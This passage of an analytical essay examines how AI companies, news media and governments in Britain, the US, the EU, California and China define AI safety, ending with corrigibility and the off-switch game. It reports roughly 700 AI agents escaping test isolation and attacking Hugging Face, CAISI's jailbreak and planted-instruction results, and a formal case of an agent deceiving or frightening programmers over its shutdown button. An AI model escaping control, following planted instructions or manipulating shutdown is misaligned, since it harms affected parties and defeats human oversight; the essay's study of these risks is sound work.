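In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported that AI systems had out-persuaded human experts. This is better evidence of the capability than a "medium" score on a company's own scale. But both companies had already decided to list manipulation, so the finding cannot explain those decisions. It also doesn't settle whether OpenAI was wrong to drop persuasion, because a model could out-persuade experts without anyone using it to cause harm on the scale that the Preparedness Framework requires.

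OpenAI has since changed the Model Spec too, one of the places to which it had moved persuasion. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October 2026 the company reorganised the Spec around five values. One is human agency, and under the new version, models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect this.

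### Discrimination and the size of a harm

Most frontier frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. Silva and Oduro point out that a model could systematically disadvantage Black applicants in housing or employment without triggering any of these frameworks' safeguards. They name two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also releases models, lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, covers harm from ordinary use without malicious intent, including discriminatory outcomes.

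The difference is unlikely to come from the models, since researchers have found bias in language models from many developers. Cohere's customers may explain it better. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications could face a discrimination claim, so its supplier has a commercial reason to treat bias as a risk. A company whose main worry is that a stranger will use its chatbot to make a weapon has less reason to. This is an inference from what the companies sell, and they may have had other reasons.

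Discrimination can do enough damage to count as a severe harm, so companies can't fully defend the omission by saying that their frameworks are for the largest harms. If a hiring model cost 10 million people $20,000 each in lost wages, the $200 billion total would fall within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI could still exclude it because employers could have discriminated on that scale with the tools of 2021, or because courts could order them to compensate the applicants. Its criteria favour harms that are new and sudden, which racial discrimination in hiring is not.

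A company can leave discrimination out of its framework and still work on it. OpenAI tests its models for social bias and says that its wider safety work deals with many harms below the framework's threshold. The omission matters because a company can publish a poor score for bias and still release the model without breaking its framework.

### When rivals take the same risk

Even for a capability that most companies track, the acceptable level of risk can depend on competitors. If another developer releases a model with the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind likewise considers marginal risk, taking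 into account the capabilities and safeguards of other public models.

This is reasonable for a single company. Suppose an unprotected model already allows 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and releasing another would add five. The second developer can truthfully say that its release would barely change the total. But if six developers reason this way, together they add 30 attacks, and each can still describe its share as small. Whether a release is acceptable then depends partly on the order in which companies act, even if their models are identical.

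Google DeepMind says that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. If only one company refuses to help attackers, they can use another company's model.

### Emotional reliance

Reports of harm seem to have had more influence on how OpenAI tests for dependence on chatbots. Some users become so attached to a chatbot that they withdraw from other people, and some develop delusions that the chatbot encourages. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it was already studying, separately from the framework, how its models affect emotional well-being. That month it also withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

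Public attention grew over the next few months. In June, the New York Times reported on people whose conversations with ChatGPT had fed their delusions. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI's baseline safety tests for new models already covered suicide and self-harm. On 27 October, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide.

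OpenAI also published an estimate that about 0.15% of active users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time. Attachment is not always harmful, so this figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT hurt.

The evidence of danger had therefore changed by October, whereas it had not when OpenAI removed persuasion in April. The danger is hard to separate from the publicity because the reporting and the lawsuit were part of the evidence. OpenAI's own research and the failed update also gave it reasons to act, so the order of events does not prove that it acted because of the press. Still, OpenAI applied the safety label only after reporters, lawyers and researchers had documented the danger.

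Emotional reliance is also handled separately from weapons and cyberattacks. It is covered by baseline safety tests, and a model can do badly on those without reaching any level in the Preparedness Framework. The companies' definitions of manipulation don't fit the problem well either. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse, so its definition requires someone who intends to use the model against people. But a lonely person may talk to a chatbot all night because it always agrees with him, without anyone intending to use it against him.

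### Which risks the news covers

Media researchers distinguish two ways the press can influence public opinion. Agenda-setting is the effect of how much coverage an issue gets. In 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw reported that the issues undecided voters considered important in an American election closely matched those the news had covered most. Framing is the effect of how a story presents an issue, including what it treats as the cause and who seems responsible. If newspapers publish 50 stories about chatbots and suicide, readers may start to think of chatbots as a safety problem. If the stories describe a defective product, readers may want the company to fix it, whereas stories about neglected teenagers may lead them to ask for better mental health care.

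Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured which AI risks the news covered in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They then used a language model to identify 12,385 articles that described harm from AI, summarise 36,793 harms and sort each harm into one of seven types. The model's classifications closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300 harms.

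Socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as greater inequality, were the most common type in South Africa (44.6% of articles) and the United States (37.3%). Malicious misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, was the most common type in the other four countries, with the highest share in Australia (38.6%). Failures and limitations of AI systems, the type closest to what technical safety researchers study, appeared in at most 21.4% of articles in any country. An article could count towards several types.

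Harm from how people interact with AI, including over-reliance and loss of autonomy, was the least covered type in all six countries, appearing in an average of 8.3% of articles. Emotional reliance would belong in this category, and OpenAI began testing for it a year after the last articles in the study were published. Coverage may have been low because few cases had been reported by then, or because reporters were rarely looking for them.

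Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check:

| Type of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote about discrimination more often than left-leaning ones, but the two groups were largely describing different harms. Examples in right-leaning outlets included Google's Gemini showing the American founding fathers as people of colour, and chatbots whose answers favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Two politicians could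 therefore agree that discrimination is a serious AI risk but want opposite changes to the same model.

The outlets also described failures of AI systems differently. Left-leaning outlets tended to describe models as unreliable, with safeguards that users could easily break. Right-leaning ones focused on dangerous capabilities, human extinction and loss of control. Right-leaning outlets covered both extinction and discrimination in their own way, contrary to the common assumption that these concerns belong to opposite political camps.

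These comparisons rest on a limited sample. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles (5.8%) came from right-leaning outlets. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles they selected, partly because many were behind paywalls, so subscription newspapers are largely missing. The study counts articles and does not measure what readers concluded from them.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same team, covers news from 27 countries over the same period, using a different classification. Societal risks received the most coverage, and existential risks came fifth of six types, ahead of only environmental risks. This counts against the claim that extinction dominated news about AI, at least by number of articles. A few prominent stories could still have had more influence than hundreds of minor ones. Both datasets end in October 2024,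 before the 2025 reporting on chatbots and delusions and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms assume that people have a limited amount of concern, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another.

"Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms. Overall, participants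 were more concerned about present harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument. A newspaper story about extinction probably does not make readers indifferent to biased hiring tools. But the critics also complain about money and official attention, which are limited in a way that concern may not be. A minister can worry about both dangers and still have funds for only one new institute. Reading a few headlines in an experiment is also different from reading years of coverage in which one kind of story crowds out another.

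### What to call the events of July 2026

Companies and reporters framed the agents' attack on Hugging Face differently. OpenAI calls it "the Hugging Face incident", as in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The word "incident" leaves the cause open, and the name identifies the victim instead of the company whose agents carried out the attack, so someone who had heard only the name might think Hugging Face was at fault. Many reporters used "breach", and a Fortune headline in August used "rogue AI attack". Anthropic described intrusions by its own models as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.

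Each name suggests a different cause and a different remedy:

| Name | Where the fault seems to lie | What seems to need fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Security breach | weak defences | networks, passwords and alarms |
| Misconfigured test | the people who set up the test | testing procedures |
| Rogue AI | the model's own tendencies | training, or the decision to build such models |

All three descriptions can be true of one event, since the failed isolation, the test's set-up and the agents' own tendencies all played a part. A company has an interest in using the first two, because they describe faults it can fix without changing its plans for more capable models. People who want to stop the development of such models have an equally obvious interest in using the term "rogue AI". That term can also make the company seem less to blame, by suggesting that the agents acted independently of the people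 who trained and ran them.

Any short name for an incident leaves out some details. CNA wrote that "an autonomous AI agent hacked Hugging Face during testing", although about 700 agents were involved. If one agent had done it, the obvious remedy would be to contain or retrain that agent. Because about 700 took part, the developer also has to ask how they communicated and why so many joined in.

The names don't seem to have determined what OpenAI did, since its November account describes remedies for both security and alignment. The company now trains its most capable models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has its strongest models try to break out. It also requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI writes that the attack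 showed why it should not rely on isolation alone.

Reporters can also change the apparent reason for a safety measure. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. From the headline, a reader would think that OpenAI was responding to harm already done. The article's summary instead links the revision to Astra nearing a critical level of cybersecurity ability, which would lead a reader to think that OpenAI was preparing for a more dangerous model. OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework on 1 September, when it placed Astra at that level.

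Evidence about better alarms partly supports the security description. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system to see whether it would have caught the agents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. An alert that early might have let staff stop the attack, but it would not have made the agents any less inclined to attack.

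The choice of name affects more than public relations, because OpenAI's categories from May 2026 treat cyberattacks and loss of control differently. The Frontier Governance Framework describes cyber risk largely as help for malicious people, and loss of control as including a model that evades its developer's controls. No malicious person directed the agents in July, and they did evade controls, so their behaviour fits loss of control at least as well as it fits a cyberattack. When OpenAI published the framework, its risk levels for cyberattacks were firm, but most of its levels for loss of control were still exploratory.

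## How governments and laws decide what counts as safety

Some categories in companies' safety frameworks come from law. OpenAI began listing manipulation again in May 2026 while explaining how it complied with laws in California and the European Union. But governments disagree about which dangers belong on such lists, and the British and American governments each changed theirs after an election. A change of government should make little difference to these lists if officials relied only on evidence about danger.

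### The United Kingdom replaces "safety" with "security"

The United Kingdom gave its AI Safety Institute a wide remit in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four subjects for its first tests:

- abilities that could help attackers, for example in biology or hacking;
- effects on society, including psychological harm, manipulation, loss of privacy, biased outputs and discrimination;
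- how well a system's safeguards work;
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described risks ranging "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The government wanted the institute to study these risks and leave others to decide which to accept. It did not want the institute to declare any system "safe" or to decide whether a company could release one.

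On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous summer, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government promised work on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team on criminal misuse, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

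Kyle gave his reasons ten days later. His statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, he added that the change met public expectations of such an organisation (Kyle, 2025). Neither reason is evidence that biased systems do less harm than people had thought.

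Critics thought the work would change a lot. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the scope of its AI institute, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the government's institute also no longer seemed to be focusing on the possibility of AI getting out of control.

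Kyle's claim of continuity has some support. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* had left bias, discrimination and misinformation to other international and domestic processes. The institute's first published test results, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, agents and safeguards, but not bias. However, the founding document listed discrimination, and Meyer notes that the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks. Bias was therefore part of the institute's official definition of safety, even if its staff spent little time on it.

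The institute's work since then counts against Meyer more than against Birtwistle. In July 2025 it set up a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, and it has kept testing agents that might act outside their operators' control. It has also continued to study some harms to society. Its researchers measured how well AI persuades people, and in December 2025 it reported that a third of British adults surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year. The institute still studies psychological harm and manipulation but has dropped discrimination, which was in the same paragraph of its 2023 remit.

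Kyle's wording suggests why. He told Parliament that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", as though bias required such a decision and weapons did not. Supporters of the technical view similarly prefer to focus on harms that hardly anyone disputes. Focusing on such harms is a reasonable way to keep a small testing body out of political arguments. However, the institute still has to judge how much help with a weapon is too much, and a harm that is hard to define may be as large as one that is easy to define.

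Whether the narrower remit left a gap depends on who took over the work. Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government competition opened in 2023 that offered up to £400,000 for ways to reduce bias. The taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million, and a competition cannot force developers to hand over models for testing. The Equality Act still forbids employers to discriminate, whether or not they use AI.

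The renamed institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned that the language of security could weaken scrutiny of security risks, because officials might use it to approve AI for military use after superficial checks. She wanted evaluators to be independent of partnerships with industry.

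### What Parliament wants back

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the harms that the AI Security Institute had dropped. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee's report published on 14 September 2026, concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee called for an AI Bill, a single regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, UK Parliament's announcement of the report, points out that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power.

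The Joint Committee on Human Rights looked beyond present harms. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, it considered prohibiting activities ranging from the use of software that infers people's emotions to the development of artificial superintelligence. Many safety and ethics researchers publish separately, but the committee put a concern from each field on the same list because both threaten rights. ITPro's headline, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, used the word "safety" for proposals that the committee had justified mainly in terms of human rights.

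The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government replied in November without committing to an AI Bill, a statutory oversight body or legal powers for the institute.

A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee wants the government to make that decision and answer to Parliament for it. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, ministers would set the limits, the institute would supply technical evidence and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company applied its own threshold and judged for itself whether its models met it.

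This is Lowrance's distinction between measuring risk and judging it, with a different public body for each task. In practice the bodies' roles would overlap. An institute influences the evidence ministers will see when it decides how to score a model's cheating or how hard to search for its hidden abilities, much as Douglas's pathologist influences the evidence when she classifies a doubtful growth.

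The government's emphasis moved again on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement: control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public confidence that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The list does not include discrimination. Burnham called the subject "AI safety", 21 months after his party removed "safety" from the institute's name.

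The government had new evidence when it moved this danger up its list, unlike in 2025, when it took another danger off. In a briefing to Burnham, the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham also cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the government was treating as AI-enabled while it investigated.

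### The United States replaces "safety" with "standards"

The American institute began with an even broader idea of safety. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, covered issues including civil rights, lost jobs and biosecurity. Wang calls safety in such documents a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that different groups can work on together without agreeing on exactly what it is. A civil rights lawyer and a virologist could both support the order because it addressed each one's concern. The disadvantage is that the next government can keep one group's concern and discard the other's.

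Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In March 2025, Wired reported that the institute had sent its outside research partners a new agreement that dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and prioritized reducing "ideological bias". The July 2025 AI Action Plan also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the institute, to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk.

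Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He complained that people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. Lutnick objected to the institute's idea of safety, whereas Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, had said that bias was another department's business.

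"Demonstrable" sounds like a technical criterion, and in part CAISI applied it as one. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, which included these results:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that someone had planted in their material.
- With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
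- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party.

An evaluator could repeat all three measurements. Nearly any government would want to know about the first two, since a hijacked agent is a problem for whoever is using it. Governments could disagree about the third, because an American official counts it against a model if it repeats the Chinese Communist Party's account of Taiwan, while a Chinese official could object if it doesn't. CAISI could reasonably say that it counted only inaccurate or misleading claims, but it chose to look for claims from one government.

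On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The vocabulary comes from company accounting, where an auditor checks whether a firm's controls work. An auditor of AI companies would similarly need someone to say what the controls are meant to prevent. The accord's title refers to what the technology might become, not to safety, but MercoPress, a news agency, called it a "safety accord" in its headline.

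### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

American states have been more exact about outcomes. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, obliges the developers of the largest models to publish how they deal with "catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act does much the same. Both contain a threshold of harm, and the threshold changed as the bills went through:

| Bill | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What became of it |
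|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | "mass casualties", with no number | at least $500 million | Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | legislators amended it |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | takes effect in January 2027 |

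New York lowered its threshold from 100 people to 50 because Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the state's law to match California's, not because of new evidence about disasters that kill between 50 and 100 people. A common threshold lets a company use one set of procedures in both states, but the number is a convention, like a speed limit.

In addition to its numerical threshold, SB 53 requires that the deaths or damage come from a single incident and that the model have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

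An invented example shows how much these conditions exclude. Suppose people put two billion medical questions a year to a chatbot, and one answer in ten million contributes to a death. The chatbot then contributes to 200 deaths a year, in 200 separate incidents. Compare this with two disasters that each kill 60 people:

| Case | Deaths in a year | Most deaths in one incident | Within SB 53's definition? |
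|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help to someone who makes and releases a nerve agent | 60 | 60 | yes |
| A chatbot gives wrong medical answers to one person at a time | 200 | 1 | no, each incident is too small |
| A model used across a hospital network miscalculates doses one night | 60 | 60 | no, the failure is not one of the listed kinds |

The chatbot contributes to more than three times as many deaths as the nerve agent but never comes near the threshold. Even if it became ten times as dangerous and contributed to 2,000 deaths a year, it would still fall outside the definition.

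Legislators can defend treating disasters that kill many people at once differently from deaths that happen one at a time. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals, and nobody gets the chance to learn from the first few deaths. When people die one at a time, doctors may notice a pattern, families can sue and regulators can act before the total grows. California also addressed some smaller harms in a separate law passed the same autumn, SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. But lawsuits and regulation can limit scattered deaths only if somebody notices the pattern. When one answer in ten million is wrong, each affected family sees what looks like an ordinary medical mistake, and only a statistician with access to many records could detect the pattern.

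Neither law specifies how much risk is tolerable. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk of catastrophe without specifying a probability, and it leaves large developers to describe their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The legislature has therefore decided which outcomes count but left companies to decide how likely those outcomes may be. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found this arrangement unsatisfactory in Britain.

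### The European Union puts rights next to safety

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets out to protect "health, safety, fundamental rights" together. It gives rights the same legal standing as safety, so it can address discrimination without calling it a safety problem. The Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk and will require its suppliers to manage risks to applicants' rights and check their data for bias. People who want discrimination to count as a safety matter often care more about getting these protections than about the word "safety".

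The Act has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models, whose developers must assess "systemic risks". It defines these as risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant effect on the European market, because of the models' reach or their possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is too general to test a model against, so independent experts, with comments from about a thousand participants, drafted a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply.

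The first draft, in November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies might consider. The final version, of July 2025, specifies four risks that every company following this part of the Code must assess:

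- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

A company has to test whether its model could help to make a weapon. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it makes the first judgement about whether a danger it finds is systemic. If it concludes that bias in its model isn't a systemic risk, it does not have to run an equivalent test for discrimination.

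The drafters' choice is defensible under the Act's definition. Small, old models are biased too, so bias is hardly specific to advanced capabilities, while models become more useful to weapon-makers as they improve. A supplier of hiring software is also better placed to test for discrimination, because it knows the job and the applicants. This is the system view's argument for assessing a product where people use it.

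This argument is not conclusive. Older models could also mislead people, yet the drafters kept manipulation on the list. The Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination in the same passage as weapons and cyberattacks, as examples of systemic risk. The Act would therefore have supported listing discrimination, and the drafters did list it for several months. Civil society groups protested when the drafters removed it.

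Like the American statutes, the Code has each company define its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk. The company must explain them to the European AI Office, which supervises these models. European officials can question the criteria, but the company proposes them first.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. English translators have to choose between them, so documents from the same national committee appear in English as an AI "Safety" Governance Framework and as Basic "Security" Requirements for generative AI. Kyle's renaming of the institute from "Safety" to "Security" would be difficult to express in Chinese.

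The Chinese category is broad because the state's concept of security covers the political system as well as people and equipment. Having one word for safety and security does not explain this breadth. German also uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both, and German law does not treat criticism of the government as a fault in a chatbot.

In 2024 the committee issued requirements for generative AI, which formed the basis of a national standard in force since November 2025. The requirements list 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", for example by inciting people to subvert state power or damaging the country's image. The second is discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health and other characteristics. The other three cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights such as privacy, and answers too unreliable for sensitive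 uses such as medicine.

The 2024 document sets numerical tests for these risks. A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. When assessors sample at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about Chinese history, culture and politics, so a model that refused to discuss China at all would fail.

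Few official documents state the tolerable level of failure so exactly. A model may give at most 100 unacceptable answers to a sample of 1,000 questions. Two laboratories that used the same questions and marking rules could agree on whether a model had passed, but they would partly be measuring loyalty to a political system. The test's exactness does not show that the requirement concerns danger. The same applies to CAISI's count of Chinese narratives.

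China's list also includes the dangers that Western governments fear. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 mentioned systems that might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. The second version, a year later, gave more attention to loss of control and to models spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chinese officials had little reason to borrow these concerns from American politics.

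### What the lists have in common

The table compares the main list each government or law has for advanced AI. The British entry covers the institute's work since 2025. The United States entry covers the remit Lutnick gave CAISI and CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek's models.

| Danger | United Kingdom | United States | California | European Union (Code) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
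| Cyberattacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Loss of control | yes | not named | yes | yes | yes |
| Manipulation | yes | foreign influence | no | yes | yes |
| Discrimination | no | no | no | if the company finds it systemic | yes |
| Political content | no | Chinese party narratives | no | no | yes |

Weapons and cyberattacks are on every list, and loss of control is on all but one. The governments of China and the United States share few political values, so their agreement is some evidence that these dangers do not depend on anyone's ideology. Defenders of the technical view would expect this agreement.

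But the five lists are not independent of one another. British, American, European and Chinese officials attended the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration. Experts who advise one government often advise others, and all of them depend partly on what a few companies disclose.

All governments also fear attacks on their territory and networks, whether or not AI is involved, and have ministries to deal with them, so weapons and hacking appear on any official list of AI risks. Governments may agree on these risks partly because they threaten the state, whereas someone refused a flat by a biased system has no comparable ministry to turn to. The view that safety is socially defined can thus explain some of the overlap between official lists as well as the differences.

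Loss of control is harder for the social view to explain. When the British institute put it on its list in 2023, it was a speculative worry that no ministry had been responsible for. Governments have since had actual cases to consider, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The subject has also become more prominent in London, even though the governing party is the one that dropped "safety" from the institute's name. If the category followed only political fashion, it would probably have faded after the renaming.

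The opposite happened with discrimination. The US and British governments removed it from what they counted as AI safety within months of each other, and European drafters demoted it the same spring, although none of them claimed that AI systems had become less biased. They cannot have done this because discrimination is impossible to test for, since Chinese regulators require companies to test for it. The politics around the word had changed, and in Britain and Europe so had views about which institution should deal with the harm.

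## Whether keeping AI under human control can be separated from wider social concerns

Loss of control has stayed on most official lists of harms, while discrimination has come off several, possibly because concern about loss of control requires less agreement about values. The governments of China and the United States want different political answers from a chatbot, but both want it to stop when they tell it to. Someone who thinks safety is a technical property could therefore replace the list of harms with a single requirement that an AI system stop whenever an authorised person tells it to. Engineers could test for this without deciding whether a hiring tool is fair or how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

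Roytburg and Miller similarly describe a divide between safety researchers, who treat alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers, who treat it as a problem of justice. They think the two belong together, because a "truly safe system must be just" and a just system must be controllable. The first claim is hard to accept as a definition of safety. A landlord's robot might unlawfully evict a family but stop the moment the landlord told it to. The robot would be under control while doing an injustice. Control and justice are therefore distinct, though it may still be impossible to secure one without the other.

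### Building a machine that accepts correction

It is easy to make a simple program stop. The difficulty starts when a system can plan well enough to disable the switch or talk people out of using it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". At a minimum, it has to:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
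- avoid deceiving or manipulating them;
- repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault;
- make sure that any new agents it creates are correctable too.

An obvious approach is to give the agent one score for doing its task if nobody presses the button, and another for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the second score can be too low or too high. Suppose an agent expects 100 points for its task, and there is a 20% chance that the programmers will press the button. By doing the task slightly worse, for 99 points, it could either talk them out of pressing it or alarm them so much that the chance rises to 90%. These invented numbers give the following expected scores:

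| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 99 | 54.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 120 | 99 | 189.9 |

An agent that maximises its score would deceive its programmers in the top row and frighten them in the bottom row. It would leave the button alone only in the middle row, where it expects the same score whether it shuts down or continues. But this indifference also means it has no incentive to repair the button.

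Soares and colleagues did not think penalties for deception would solve the problem. An agent that gains by misleading people would still look for ways to mislead them that the penalty didn't cover. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to deceive, but they knew of no design that met all their requirements for shutdown.

The definition of corrigibility attracts people who see safety as a technical property mainly because it doesn't refer to discrimination, weapons or any other harm. But it depends on the creators' judgment, so if a company's engineers decide that their model's refusal to help with fraud is an error, a corrigible model lets them correct it.

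### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give a machine an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is unsure how much she would value the action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

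Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, and that she knows which. The robot's options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best for the robot because the human allows the action only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human chooses rationally, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. When the human presses the off switch, the robot learns that its plan was a mistake, which it would not learn from a power cut.

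The proof assumes that she chooses well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. Adults make mistakes too. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and compare the robot above with one that is 95% sure its action is good:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 10% of the time |
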